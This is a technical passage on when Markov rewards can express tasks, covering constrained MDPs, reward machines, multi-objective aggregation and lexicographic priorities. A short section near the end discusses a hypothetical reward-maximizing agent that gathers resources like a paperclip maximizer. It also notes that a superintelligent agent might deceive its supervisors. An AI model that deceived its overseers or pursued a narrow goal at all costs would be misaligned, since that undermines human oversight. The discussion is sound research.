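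Whether a Markov reward can express this task depends on where the robot starts. If it always starts at the centre, straight walks in different directions share only that first cell, so the robot's later position shows which way it has been going. A reward of 1 can then be given for moving right in the cells directly right of the centre, up in the cells directly above it, and so on, and for moving in any direction at the centre. All four straight walks do equally well, and any turn loses reward.

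In a plain-language account of the work, Abel and colleagues use a task without this loophole, in which a robot must go all the way round a grid with an obstacle in the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same cells. If both are optimal, so is moving clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next, which sends the robot back and forth between those two cells forever.

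As the first section showed, "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" can't be the only optimal policy, and the reason is closely related. Its expected reward per round is the average of the rewards for the three moves, which can't exceed the largest of them. It can still be one of several optimal policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that every policy, including a random one, is optimal under some reward.

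### States the agent never enters

Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues is less troubling. An agent never leaves its starting state, and Alice accepts only one policy, which prescribes an action for that state and one for a second state. No reward can rank this policy above one that differs only in the second state, because the agent never reaches that state and the two returns are identical.

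Bowling and colleagues exclude this case, like that of the warehouse robot that would or wouldn't brake for a child, because they compare policies only by the histories they produce. One of Pitis's axioms also excludes such preferences.

This seems right, and a designer who does care about the second state can give the agent some chance, however small, of starting there. The two policies then produce different histories, and a reward can separate them. The door task is no easier when the robot may start at either door, because the weights change but the sum still has one term per door.

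### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give a procedure that takes an environment and a task and returns a suitable reward if there is one. It first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. For "front open, back shut", the counts are 5.26 for opening the front door, 4.74 for shutting the back door and 0 for the rest. A policy's return is the sum of each count times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the rewards, which are the unknowns. The requirement that one policy beat another by at least ε is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the rewards that maximize ε. If the maximum ε is positive, the procedure outputs those rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward captures the task.

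The procedure compares the good policies only with their bad neighbours, which are bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. Comparing every good policy with every bad one would take far too long. An environment with just four states and three actions already has 81 policies, but each policy has only eight neighbours.

This shortcut works because, in an MDP, one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. Suppose every good policy has a higher return than all the bad neighbours. A path of such changes that starts at a good policy can't leave the good set, because its first step outside would lower the return. So some good policy is optimal. A path from a bad policy to that optimum must enter the good set through one of the bad neighbours. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy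 and worse than every good policy, so the starting policy is worse than every good policy too.

In the two-door example, the two unwanted policies are the only neighbours of the wanted ones, and ε cannot be positive because of the equation from the proof.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes Alice's list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous. The method also requires that rewards can be any real number. If they must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a policy order has a suitable reward is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

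Alice can try to cover several environments with one reward by pooling their inequalities in a single program, but this can fail even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose a robot should press button 1 when a lamp is on and button 2 when it is off. In one house, button 1 does nothing and button 2 toggles the lamp, so following this rule keeps the lamp on. In another house, the buttons are swapped, so the same rule keeps the lamp off. The robot can learn the rule in the first house from a reward for the lamp being on, and in the second from a reward for the lamp being off, but no single reward based on the lamp alone works in both.

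Abel and colleagues restrict this proof to rewards that depend only on the state, though they suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards. A reward that also depends on the action solves the lamp problem by giving 0 for the right button and −1 for the wrong one. But this is the recipe from the first section, and Alice can use it only if she already knows which button is right. To reward results instead, she has to know how the house is wired.

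### How often a reward exists

To see whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their procedure on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each data point. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from one another. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions.

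In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Larger sets of good policies were harder to express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell most strikingly as the good policies became more different from one another, and the condition on allowed actions explains why. If two policies differ in only one state, the reward can allow both actions there. If they differ in two states, allowing both actions in each also allows two unwanted policies that mix their actions. Rewards could express many sets under "range" that they could not express under "equal".

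Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived corner cases. That holds for randomly drawn sets of policies, but most such sets correspond to nothing anyone would want, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would run into the problem. They also caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

They also tested whether an agent can learn from the rewards the procedure produces, using a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and slippery floors. Two policies counted as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage in this comparison because a great deal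 of knowledge about the right policies was built into it.

### Several rewards with minimum levels

One way to express "exactly one door open" is to use several rewards instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum return for each reward and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets all the minimums.

When Miura's solution to the XOR task is applied to the doors, opening a door earns +1 on one scale and −1 on another, and shutting a door earns 0 on both. The minimums are 2 on the first scale and −8 on the second.

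| Policy | Return on the first scale (at least 2) | Return on the second scale (at least −8) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shut | 0 | 0 | No |
| Only the back open | 4.74 | −4.74 | Yes |
| Only the front open | 5.26 | −5.26 | Yes |
| Both open | 10 | −10 | No |

The two scales work like a lower and an upper limit on the number of open doors. A single Markov reward with a minimum can set only one such limit, so it can't separate the good policies from the bad ones on both sides of them.

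Miura proves that this works for every set of deterministic policies, provided that no good policy has the same discounted visit counts as a bad one. That condition excludes the case of the state the agent never enters. The proof treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space. The points for all possible policies, including random ones, form a solid with flat sides, and the deterministic policies are at its corners. A corner is never an average of other points in the solid, so a flat cut can separate any bad corner from all the good ones. Each cut corresponds to one reward and its minimum, so the number of rewards needed is at most the number of bad policies, though it can still be very large.

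The same geometry limits which policies the method can exclude. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every visit has visit counts exactly halfway between those of the two wanted policies. Its returns are 5 and −5, so it passes, even though it often leaves both doors open or both shut. Adding more scales can't exclude it, because its return on any scale is the average of the two wanted policies' returns, so it meets any minimum that they both meet.

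Miura suggests that tasks like XOR violate the independence axiom, whereas Bowling and colleagues say they violate temporal γ-indifference. Both can be right, because they define the outcomes of a lottery differently. If an outcome is a single visit to a door, an even mixture of the two wanted policies is the same lottery as an even mixture of the two unwanted ones, so preferring the wanted policies violates independence. If an outcome is a whole history, a utility function can reward the histories in which exactly one door is open. The problem then arises only in splitting that utility into Markov rewards.

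### Adding memory

The usual reply to these counterexamples is that the state leaves out something relevant. If the robot at the back door could tell how it had left the front door, an ordinary reward for putting the two doors in opposite positions would work. Abel and colleagues anticipated this reply in 2021 and answered that they were asking about a given environment with a given set of states. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), Abel, Barreto and colleagues turned to changing the state, and Bowling and colleagues credit them with a simple method of constructing states that resolves the XOR case.

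A reward machine is a systematic way to add such memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small automaton, with a finite number of states, that runs alongside the environment. At each step, it receives a list of the relevant events that just occurred, moves to its next state, and determines the reward. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1, while breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. Because the reward for entering the office depends on the past, it isn't Markov in the robot's location alone, but it is Markov in the location and the machine's state together.

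The following machine repairs the task of going round the obstacle in either direction:

| Machine state | Robot's move | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Clockwise | Clockwise | 1 |
| Start | Counterclockwise | Counterclockwise | 1 |
| Clockwise | Clockwise | Clockwise | 1 |
| Counterclockwise | Counterclockwise | Counterclockwise | 1 |
| Any of these | Any other move | End of run | 0 |

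With γ = 0.9, a robot that circles forever in either direction earns a return of 10. One that turns around after three moves gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and one that shuffles between two cells gets 1. The repair also satisfies Skalse and Abate's condition. The robot may go either way at the start, only clockwise in the clockwise state and only counterclockwise in the counterclockwise state, so the allowed actions no longer depend on choices made elsewhere.

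This is a good answer to XOR and to the direction task, and it weakens any claim that Markov rewards are incapable of expressing them. What the theorem establishes is that a reward can't make up for a state that omits what the task depends on. (A language model's state contains all the text so far, so it starts with much of this memory.)

Memory doesn't help in rock, paper, scissors if the goal is to be unpredictable. A machine that records the last move can reward a fixed rotation through the three, which plays each equally often, but an attentive opponent would soon learn the pattern. However much the state records, the argument about averages applies in each state, so some predictable policy always does at least as well as the random one. The bonus Pitis analyses for spreading out choices would favour the even mixture, but it depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the step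 taken.

### What the memory costs

The machine gives the agent more states to learn about. If the ring around the obstacle has eight cells, the plain task has eight states. With the machine, the robot can encounter 17 combinations of cell and machine state before the run ends, one at the start and eight for each direction. That is still a small number, but the number of machine states can double with each independent yes-or-no fact the machine has to track. Ten such facts can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states, each of which may combine with every state of the environment.

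More combinations usually mean slower learning, because experience in one needn't carry over to another. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a robot that wanders into the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. In their method, the agent is given the machine, so after each step it can work out what would have happened in every machine state and learn from these imagined steps. The agent then also learns from the visit without coffee how to reach the office, which it will need later. They prove that this method still finds an optimal policy when the learner keeps a separate estimate for every combination and tries every action in each one often enough.

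Another proposed method breaks the task into stages and learns each one separately. This can speed up learning but produce a worse policy. The robot learns to fetch coffee from the nearest machine, even if a slightly more distant one is much closer to the office. Treating the stages as independent brings back a mild form of the original problem, because the best coffee machine depends on where the robot has to go next.

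Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards are popular in large part because they are easy to compute with, not because they are expressive. They suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind many planning and learning algorithms. Dynamic programming also works with a reward machine, but the calculation has to cover the larger set of states.

A finite machine also has a finite memory. It can handle the household's two parcels, but it can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has ever visited a room. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave such tasks to agents with an external memory. The original machines also can't represent random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a more general version that can.

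The hardest requirement is that the designer must know what the machine should remember. The designer must decide which events matter and supply a detector that reports them, such as "the robot has coffee" or "the robot has broken a decoration". An owner who has never thought about draughts, for example, won't ask the robot to keep track of the front door. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that programs can also learn reward machines from data or demonstrations. The designer then doesn't have to draw the machine, but the examples must include cases in which the same action in the same place was right or wrong depending on what had happened before.

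## Several objectives at once: budgets, minimum guarantees and different time horizons

Adding memory fixed the tasks in the last section because their states left out relevant information. A task that limits average harm is harder to fix. Suppose a quarry robot decides each morning whether to blast. Blasting earns 1 and drops 1 unit of dust on the village next door, while resting earns nothing and makes no dust. The quarry's permit limits expected dust to 0.5 units a day, averaged over time.

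If the robot blasts with probability p each day, its expected earnings and expected dust both equal p. The permit allows expected dust of at most 0.5, so the best policy that ignores the past is to toss a fair coin every morning and blast on heads.

As in rock, paper, scissors, no scalar reward makes the random policy the only optimal one. If the reward is a for blasting and b for resting, the expected reward per day is b + p(a − b), which is linear in p. Its maximum is therefore at p = 0 or p = 1 unless a and b are equal, in which case every p does equally well, including p = 1, which violates the permit.

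Penalizing the robot for dust doesn't help. With a penalty of λ per unit, its expected reward is (1 − λ)p, so it does best by blasting every day if λ < 1 and never blasting if λ > 1. If λ = 1, every policy is optimal, including the coin toss.

### Constrained MDPs

The quarry is a small constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes its expected return on one reward while keeping its expected return on each of the others above a set minimum. A cap on dust is also a minimum, because dust counts as a negative reward. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. He argues that such problems are "genuinely different" from ordinary MDPs, and that the reward hypothesis therefore looks limiting to anyone whose problem includes such constraints.

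Linear programming can efficiently solve a constrained MDP when its states and transitions are known, using visit counts like those in the last section. The solution needs little randomness, since with n constraints some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. But an organization may not want any randomness. Szepesvári points out that random decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, are hard to account for. If the policy must be deterministic, even finding out whether one can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard.

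In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal wherever the agent starts, but in a constrained MDP, the best behaviour in one state can depend on how likely the agent was to start in another. Szepesvári's example has two rooms. In the left room, the agent can stay, which gives 0 on both rewards, or move right, which gives +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. In the right room, it can only stay, which gives +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0. Starting in the right room therefore offsets the −1 from moving when the agent starts on the left. An agent that always starts on the left must stay there, one that starts there three times in four can move with probability up to 1/3, and one that starts there half the time can always move.

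### Why constraints break the axioms

Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate both independence and continuity. In the quarry example, the designer's preferences violate both if the designer prefers any plan within the permit to any plan that breaks it, and prefers higher earnings among plans within the permit.

The designer's preferences violate independence, because mixing two plans with the same third option can reverse the preference between them. The designer prefers resting every day to blasting every day, because blasting every day breaks the permit. Mixing each plan equally with resting leaves the first unchanged, so it still earns nothing. The second now makes 0.5 units of expected dust and earns 0.5, so the designer prefers it.

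The designer's preferences violate continuity. The designer prefers the daily coin toss to resting, and resting to daily blasting, so continuity requires some gamble between the coin toss and daily blasting to be exactly as good as resting. But the coin toss already uses up the whole allowance, so a gamble with even a tiny chance of daily blasting breaks the permit and is worse than resting. Without that chance, the gamble is just the coin toss, which is better than resting.

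Adding memory to the state can still produce good behaviour here. If the state records what the robot did yesterday, the designer can give a reward of 1 for blasting after a rest and −1 for blasting two days running. The only optimal plan is to blast every second day, which earns as much in the long run as the coin toss. However, no reward can reproduce the designer's full ranking, no matter how much memory is added, because that ranking violates the vNM axioms.

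Suppose the robot tosses a coin on the first day and, depending on the result, either blasts every day or never blasts. The expected dust is 0.5 units a day, so the permit allows this plan, and under this ranking the designer has to rate it as highly as blasting every second day. The villagers would probably disagree, since they face an even chance of getting twice the allowed dust permanently.

They might prefer a limit on the dust that actually falls. The designer could set the utility of each run equal to its earnings if the dust stays within the limit, and to some low number if it doesn't. This preference satisfies the vNM axioms, and a counter for the dust so far provides the missing memory. Many ordinary budgets, such as a tank of fuel or a yearly quota, limit actual totals. The impossibility concerns limits on expected totals, so a designer should first check which kind of limit the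 task requires.

### Only weighted sums survive

Skalse and Abate consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as such a rule, in the same environment and with the same discount, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if a rule isn't equivalent to a fixed weighting of the rewards, no single Markov reward can represent it in that setting.

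The reason is again that returns are linear in visit counts. Two policies with equal returns on every objective must tie, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. A linear quantity that can't change while several others stay fixed must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The theorem is related to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group as a whole. Harsanyi's theorem states that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, objectives replace the members. Their result doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. An MDP can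 have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

The theorem excludes several rules that sound reasonable. One is to raise the objective that is doing worst. Another is to meet as many thresholds as possible. Suppose a robot gives 1 unit of water to one of two gardens each day, and the threshold for each garden is an average of 0.4 units a day. The table compares both rules with a weighted sum that gives the first garden a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4.

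| Chance of watering the first garden | Average for the worse-off garden | Thresholds met | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The first two rules favour sharing, but the weighted sum rises steadily as the second garden's share shrinks to nothing. Other weights can make the sum fall steadily. Equal weights keep it flat, so letting one garden die is as good as sharing.

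Skalse and Abate show that these failures are the normal case. No Markov reward can represent "raise the worst-off objective" unless one objective is always the lowest, in which case the others don't matter. Nor can one represent counting how many thresholds are met if some policies meet a threshold and others miss it. For instance, if the only rule is that the first garden needs 0.4 units, chances of 0.4 and 0.5 must tie while 0.3 is worse, and a straight line can't be flat in one stretch and sloping in another. A Markov reward also can't represent maximizing one objective while keeping another above a minimum, unless the minimum excludes no policy, no policy can exceed it, or both objectives rank policies identically. It can't represent strict priority between objectives either, except in similarly degenerate cases.

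Skalse and Abate suggest that the result arises because the best choice may depend on how much each objective has received so far. The watering robot could keep track and alternate, but it doesn't need memory. Szepesvári proves that for every policy with memory, there is a random policy without memory that has the same discounted visit counts. The robot could therefore get the same expected returns by tossing a coin each day.

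### Balance within each run

Vamplew and colleagues raise the related problem that some good compromises lose to a more extreme option under every choice of positive weights. Suppose a courier robot has three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced route scores 4 on each. With equal weights of 0.5, the balanced route gets 4 and each extreme route gets 5. With unequal weights that sum to 1, the balanced route still gets 4 and one of the extreme routes gets more than 5.

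Whether this is a defect again depends on what the owner cares about. If only the averages matter, rejecting the balanced route is correct, since a fair coin toss between the extremes averages 5 on both scales. If every trip should be reasonably fast and quiet, the coin toss doesn't help, but a scalar reward of 4 for the balanced route and 0 for the other two does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the owner's ranking no longer depends only on average speed and quiet.

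A preference for the worst-off garden can change in the same way. If the owner wants the lower of the two actual totals to be as high as possible in each season, that lower total is a utility of the whole run. A single Markov reward can therefore express a concern for balance between the gardens, provided that the balance is within each run and the state records both totals.

### Animals with several needs

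Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single objective describes an animal's behaviour, because an animal seeks food, water, warmth, company and mates, and values food more when it is hungry. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* concedes that having several drives proves little alone, because one function can combine them, and the state can include hunger to account for the changing value of food.

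The paper's own argument is based on the form of the drives. Body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds rather than maximize anything. Gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget" is then a constrained MDP. The best policy may be to forage half the time, and no scalar reward makes that policy uniquely optimal.

Lethal limits alone don't establish this. An animal starves when its actual reserves run out, however large its expected reserves were. A utility function can assign death a very low value, and a Markov reward can represent that utility if the state includes the reserves. The argument holds only if animals limit the probability of death itself, rather than weighing a strong aversion to dying against food. Foraging half the time would be weak evidence of such a limit, since an animal that is indifferent between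 foraging and hiding might do the same.

### Different time horizons

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude from this difference that no single reward signal could combine the two. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves a more precise result about objectives with different discounts.

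Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9 per step, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. Option A is worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Bob. Option B is worth 1.5 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If the robot gives them equal weight, it prefers B to A today, by 1.5 to 1. But if the same choice is one step away, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.75, so the robot plans to choose A. When the time comes, it will choose B instead. No Markov reward can fit both preferences, for the same reason that none fits the person who switches between $100 and $110.

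Pitis shows how costly such reversals can be with an agent that can work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow it faces the same table and makes the same plan, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

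Pitis's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining objectives meets all of the following conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency, Pitis's earlier condition that plans agree with later preferences. The combined preference must be indifferent whenever all the objectives are, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and every objective must be able to influence it. The method must also work for any objectives, whatever their discounts.

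Alice and Bob's case shows roughly how the proof works. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a sum with fixed weights. If two futures differ only in their value to Alice, delaying both by one step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so the combined discount for that step must be 0.9. The same reasoning for two futures that differ only in their value to Bob gives a combined discount of 0.5. Letting the discount vary from step to step doesn't help, because the two requirements conflict within a single step. If Alice and Bob had the same discount, an ordinary weighted sum would work.

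Several of these assumptions are open to question. Pitis notes that Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and asks whether there might likewise be an objectively correct discount that everyone should share. Such a discount would remove the problem, but the paper does not settle whether one exists.

### Weights that remember

Pitis keeps the axioms and lets the weights depend on history. After each step, the robot multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount. Alice and Bob start with weights of 1 and 1. After one wait, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.75, as the robot expected, and it now carries out its plan.

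The same rule stops the agent from procrastinating. After one step of play, work has a weight of 0.9 and play a weight of 0.5. Working forever from here is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work.

The reward is no longer Markov in the original state, but adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markov, and this is much less to record than the whole history. Only the ratio of the weights matters for a choice, so the theorem leaves the combined discount undetermined. Pitis calls how to set it a normative question, which people shouldn't settle by picking whatever works in practice.

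There is also an ethical problem. After ten steps, Bob's weight is about 0.3% of Alice's, because he was impatient on the first day. If he is still there and still wants things right away, the robot will nearly ignore him. Pitis sees this as a reason not to require dynamic consistency in long plans, since it makes preferences at the start determine all later decisions.

As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes some of the original weights back in at every step. In one example, an agent gradually comes to value an occasional break. Judged by the standards of the first day, its behaviour is worth 2.635 if it ignores earlier commitments and 3.105 if it keeps 90% of the inherited weights at each step, which is close to the maximum of 3.200. In the second case, the agent still ends up taking a break every ten steps, in line with its later preferences.

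### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver and colleagues devote little space to multiple objectives. They write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and various trade-offs over time. They also argue that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward covers the special cases, while a method designed for a special problem seldom generalizes. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an online contribution to the debate, reports that Sutton was blunter after a talk in 2015, saying "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

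Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is the general case, since a scalar is a list with one entry, and that weighted combinations are too limited. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a scalar can represent any fixed weighting, as Silver and colleagues say, but that fixed weightings leave out most rules for trading off expected returns, as Vamplew and colleagues say. For trade-offs over time, Pitis shows that the scalar may need memory even when each objective is Markov.

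Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more flexible. If the quarry's permit changes from 0.5 to 0.3 units of dust, an agent that has learned about earnings and dust separately can work out a new policy from what it already knows, while one that has seen only their weighted sum may have to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues also consider the issue important for safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help, or even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend that agents keep safety and ethics as separate objectives and refer unfamiliar trade-offs to people. For example,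 if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, a system that had never weighed an animal's safety against production could call a supervisor or shut down.

The reward in the pebble example is dangerous because it leaves out everything except pebbles. A list of rewards with the same omissions would be just as dangerous, so the example doesn't show that scalar rewards are the problem. Once designers have listed the missing objectives, they can also combine them in a weighted sum. The better argument for keeping the objectives separate is that supervisors can see which trade-off the agent is making and change it. This argument is about oversight, so it could hold even if a scalar reward could represent every preference. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its supervisors anyway.

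### Rewards that change during training

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) takes a position between the two camps. It considers goals that minimize a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A function is convex if its value at a mixture is never higher than the corresponding average of its values, so a mixture of policies never does worse than the average of those policies. These goals include constrained MDPs, imitating an expert's pattern of visits, and exploring every state as evenly as possible. The paper confirms that a fixed reward isn't enough for the goals that need a random policy.

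But a changing reward is enough. The method is a game between two algorithms. One sets the reward based on how the agent has behaved so far, and the other is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the current reward. In the quarry, the changing part of the reward is the penalty per unit of dust, called a Lagrange multiplier in optimization. Suppose the penalty starts at 0.9, rises by 0.2 after a round with too much dust and falls by 0.2 after a round with too little. When the penalty is 0.9, the robot learns to blast every day, so the penalty rises to 1.1. The robot then learns to rest, and the penalty falls back to 0.9. Neither policy is right, but the average of the two has exactly 0.5 units of dust.

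Zahavy and colleagues prove that this average approaches the best solution as the rounds continue, provided that both algorithms learn well enough. With suitable algorithms, running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed bound on the error. The designer can turn the average visit counts into one random policy. In the quarry, that policy is the daily coin toss. The guarantee covers the example of the worst-off garden, because raising the lower of two expected returns is a convex goal in this sense. It doesn't cover goals that count how many thresholds are met, for which the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result.

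The average matters because the latest policy may never settle. Szepesvári shows this with a problem that is almost a mirror image of the quarry, with one state, two actions and a threshold of 0.5. The policy keeps swinging between the extremes if it changes quickly and the Lagrange multiplier changes slowly, but it settles at 0.5 if the speeds are reversed. He found that nearly all the papers using two speeds had chosen the first arrangement, although he said he hadn't seen a complete analysis of the second.

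With these methods, a standard learning algorithm can produce the behaviour the quarry designer wants, even though no single reward represents the designer's preference. The preference is instead represented in the rule that adjusts the penalty, and that rule includes the limit of 0.5 as a separate number.

Developers of language models face the same choice between fixed weights and changing rewards. Many now grade each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and train on the weighted average. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the criteria into five classes, such as accuracy, completeness and communication quality, and trains on one class at a time. The models were trained on 4,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-annotated rubrics, and tested on another 1,000. With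 the same number of training updates, alternating between classes scored higher than using the weighted average for all four sizes of Qwen3 tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest model scored 0.576 with alternation and 0.556 with the weighted average, while the largest scored 0.788 and 0.762.

Lan and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces the differences in reward between answers. When they sampled 16 answers to each prompt, the variance of the averaged reward was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. This can be only part of the explanation, because their main training method divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. The test score is also a single number, so the gains are evidence that alternating helps a model learn, but not that a weighted average fails to express the graders' criteria.

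The order of the classes also affected the results, and Lan and colleagues added a search that chooses the next class based on the model's performance. Developers who give up fixed weights still have to decide what to train on next and when to stop, and those decisions set the trade-off between the objectives.

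## Safety above everything: priorities that cannot be traded

Any weighted sum of rewards sets a rate of exchange between them, but some people want certain things never to be exchanged. Suppose a program controls a hydroelectric dam above a town. Storing more water generates more power but slightly raises the chance that the dam will fail. The town council tells the program to choose the plan with the lower chance of failure, however much power that sacrifices, and to prefer more power only when two plans are equally risky. This is a lexicographic preference, in which the second criterion matters only when options tie on the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

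### The violation of continuity

Let A be a year at full power, B a year at half power and F a dam failure. The council prefers A to B and B to F. Continuity therefore requires some probability p at which the gamble "A with probability p, otherwise F" is exactly as good as B. If p = 1, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B. If p is below 1, even 0.999999999, the gamble adds a chance of failure and is worse than B. No value of p makes the gamble and B equally good, so the council's preferences violate continuity.

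The council's preference satisfies the other three vNM axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because the council ranks all plans first by risk and then by expected power, counting a failure as no power. Independence holds because mixing two plans with the same third plan shrinks their differences in risk and expected power but doesn't reverse them, and ties remain ties. The quarry's permit in the last section violated independence as well as continuity.

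Since expected return obeys continuity, no scalar reward can rank all gambles as the council does. A classical proof shows that no other real-valued score can either. We can describe each plan by two numbers between 0 and 1, the chance x that the dam holds and the power y that it generates if it does. The plans then fill a square. Suppose a function f gives each plan a score that matches the council's order.

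1. For each x above 0, the council prefers full power (x, 1) to no power (x, 0). So f(x, 1) is higher than f(x, 0), and there is an interval between the two scores.
2. The intervals for different values of x can't overlap. If x′ is larger than x, the council prefers even (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the whole interval for x′ is above the one for x.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, so each x has a fraction that no other x shares.
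4. But one can list all the fractions as first, second, third and so on, and no such list can include all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions, so f doesn't exist.

The proof works only if the risks form a continuous range. If the council had only five plans to rank, it could score them from 1 to 5. Random policies provide that range, because a program can choose a riskier plan with any probability.

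### Lists of utilities

The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 what remains of expected utility without continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* restates the theorem, a preference over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can assign each lottery a list of d numbers with two properties. The preferred lottery is the one whose list is higher at the first entry where the two lists differ, and the list for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the lists for its outcomes. If continuity holds as well, one entry is enough, and this is the vNM theorem. (With infinitely many outcomes, a finite list suffices only if there are finitely many levels of priority.)

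For the council, the first entry can be minus the probability of failure, and the second can be the expected power. As in the vNM theorem, these numbers are not unique. We can even add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing the order, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. It is therefore meaningless to ask how much more power a riskier plan is worth.

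Giving failure a utility of minus infinity cannot replace a list, because it doesn't distinguish small risks of failure from large ones. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing among three drugs. Each cures a fatal disease, but the chances that they kill the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Minus infinity times any positive probability is minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility, and the doctor could choose any of them under expected utility theory. With a list, the first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third drug is best.

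### Two numbers at every step

For preferences like the council's, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows how many entries are needed and how to build them from rewards at individual steps, two questions that Hausner's theorem leaves open. Its main axiom, Safety First, concerns a single worst outcome. If two lotteries p and q never lead to this outcome, then a gamble that gives the worst outcome with any probability ε above zero, and p otherwise, is worse than q.

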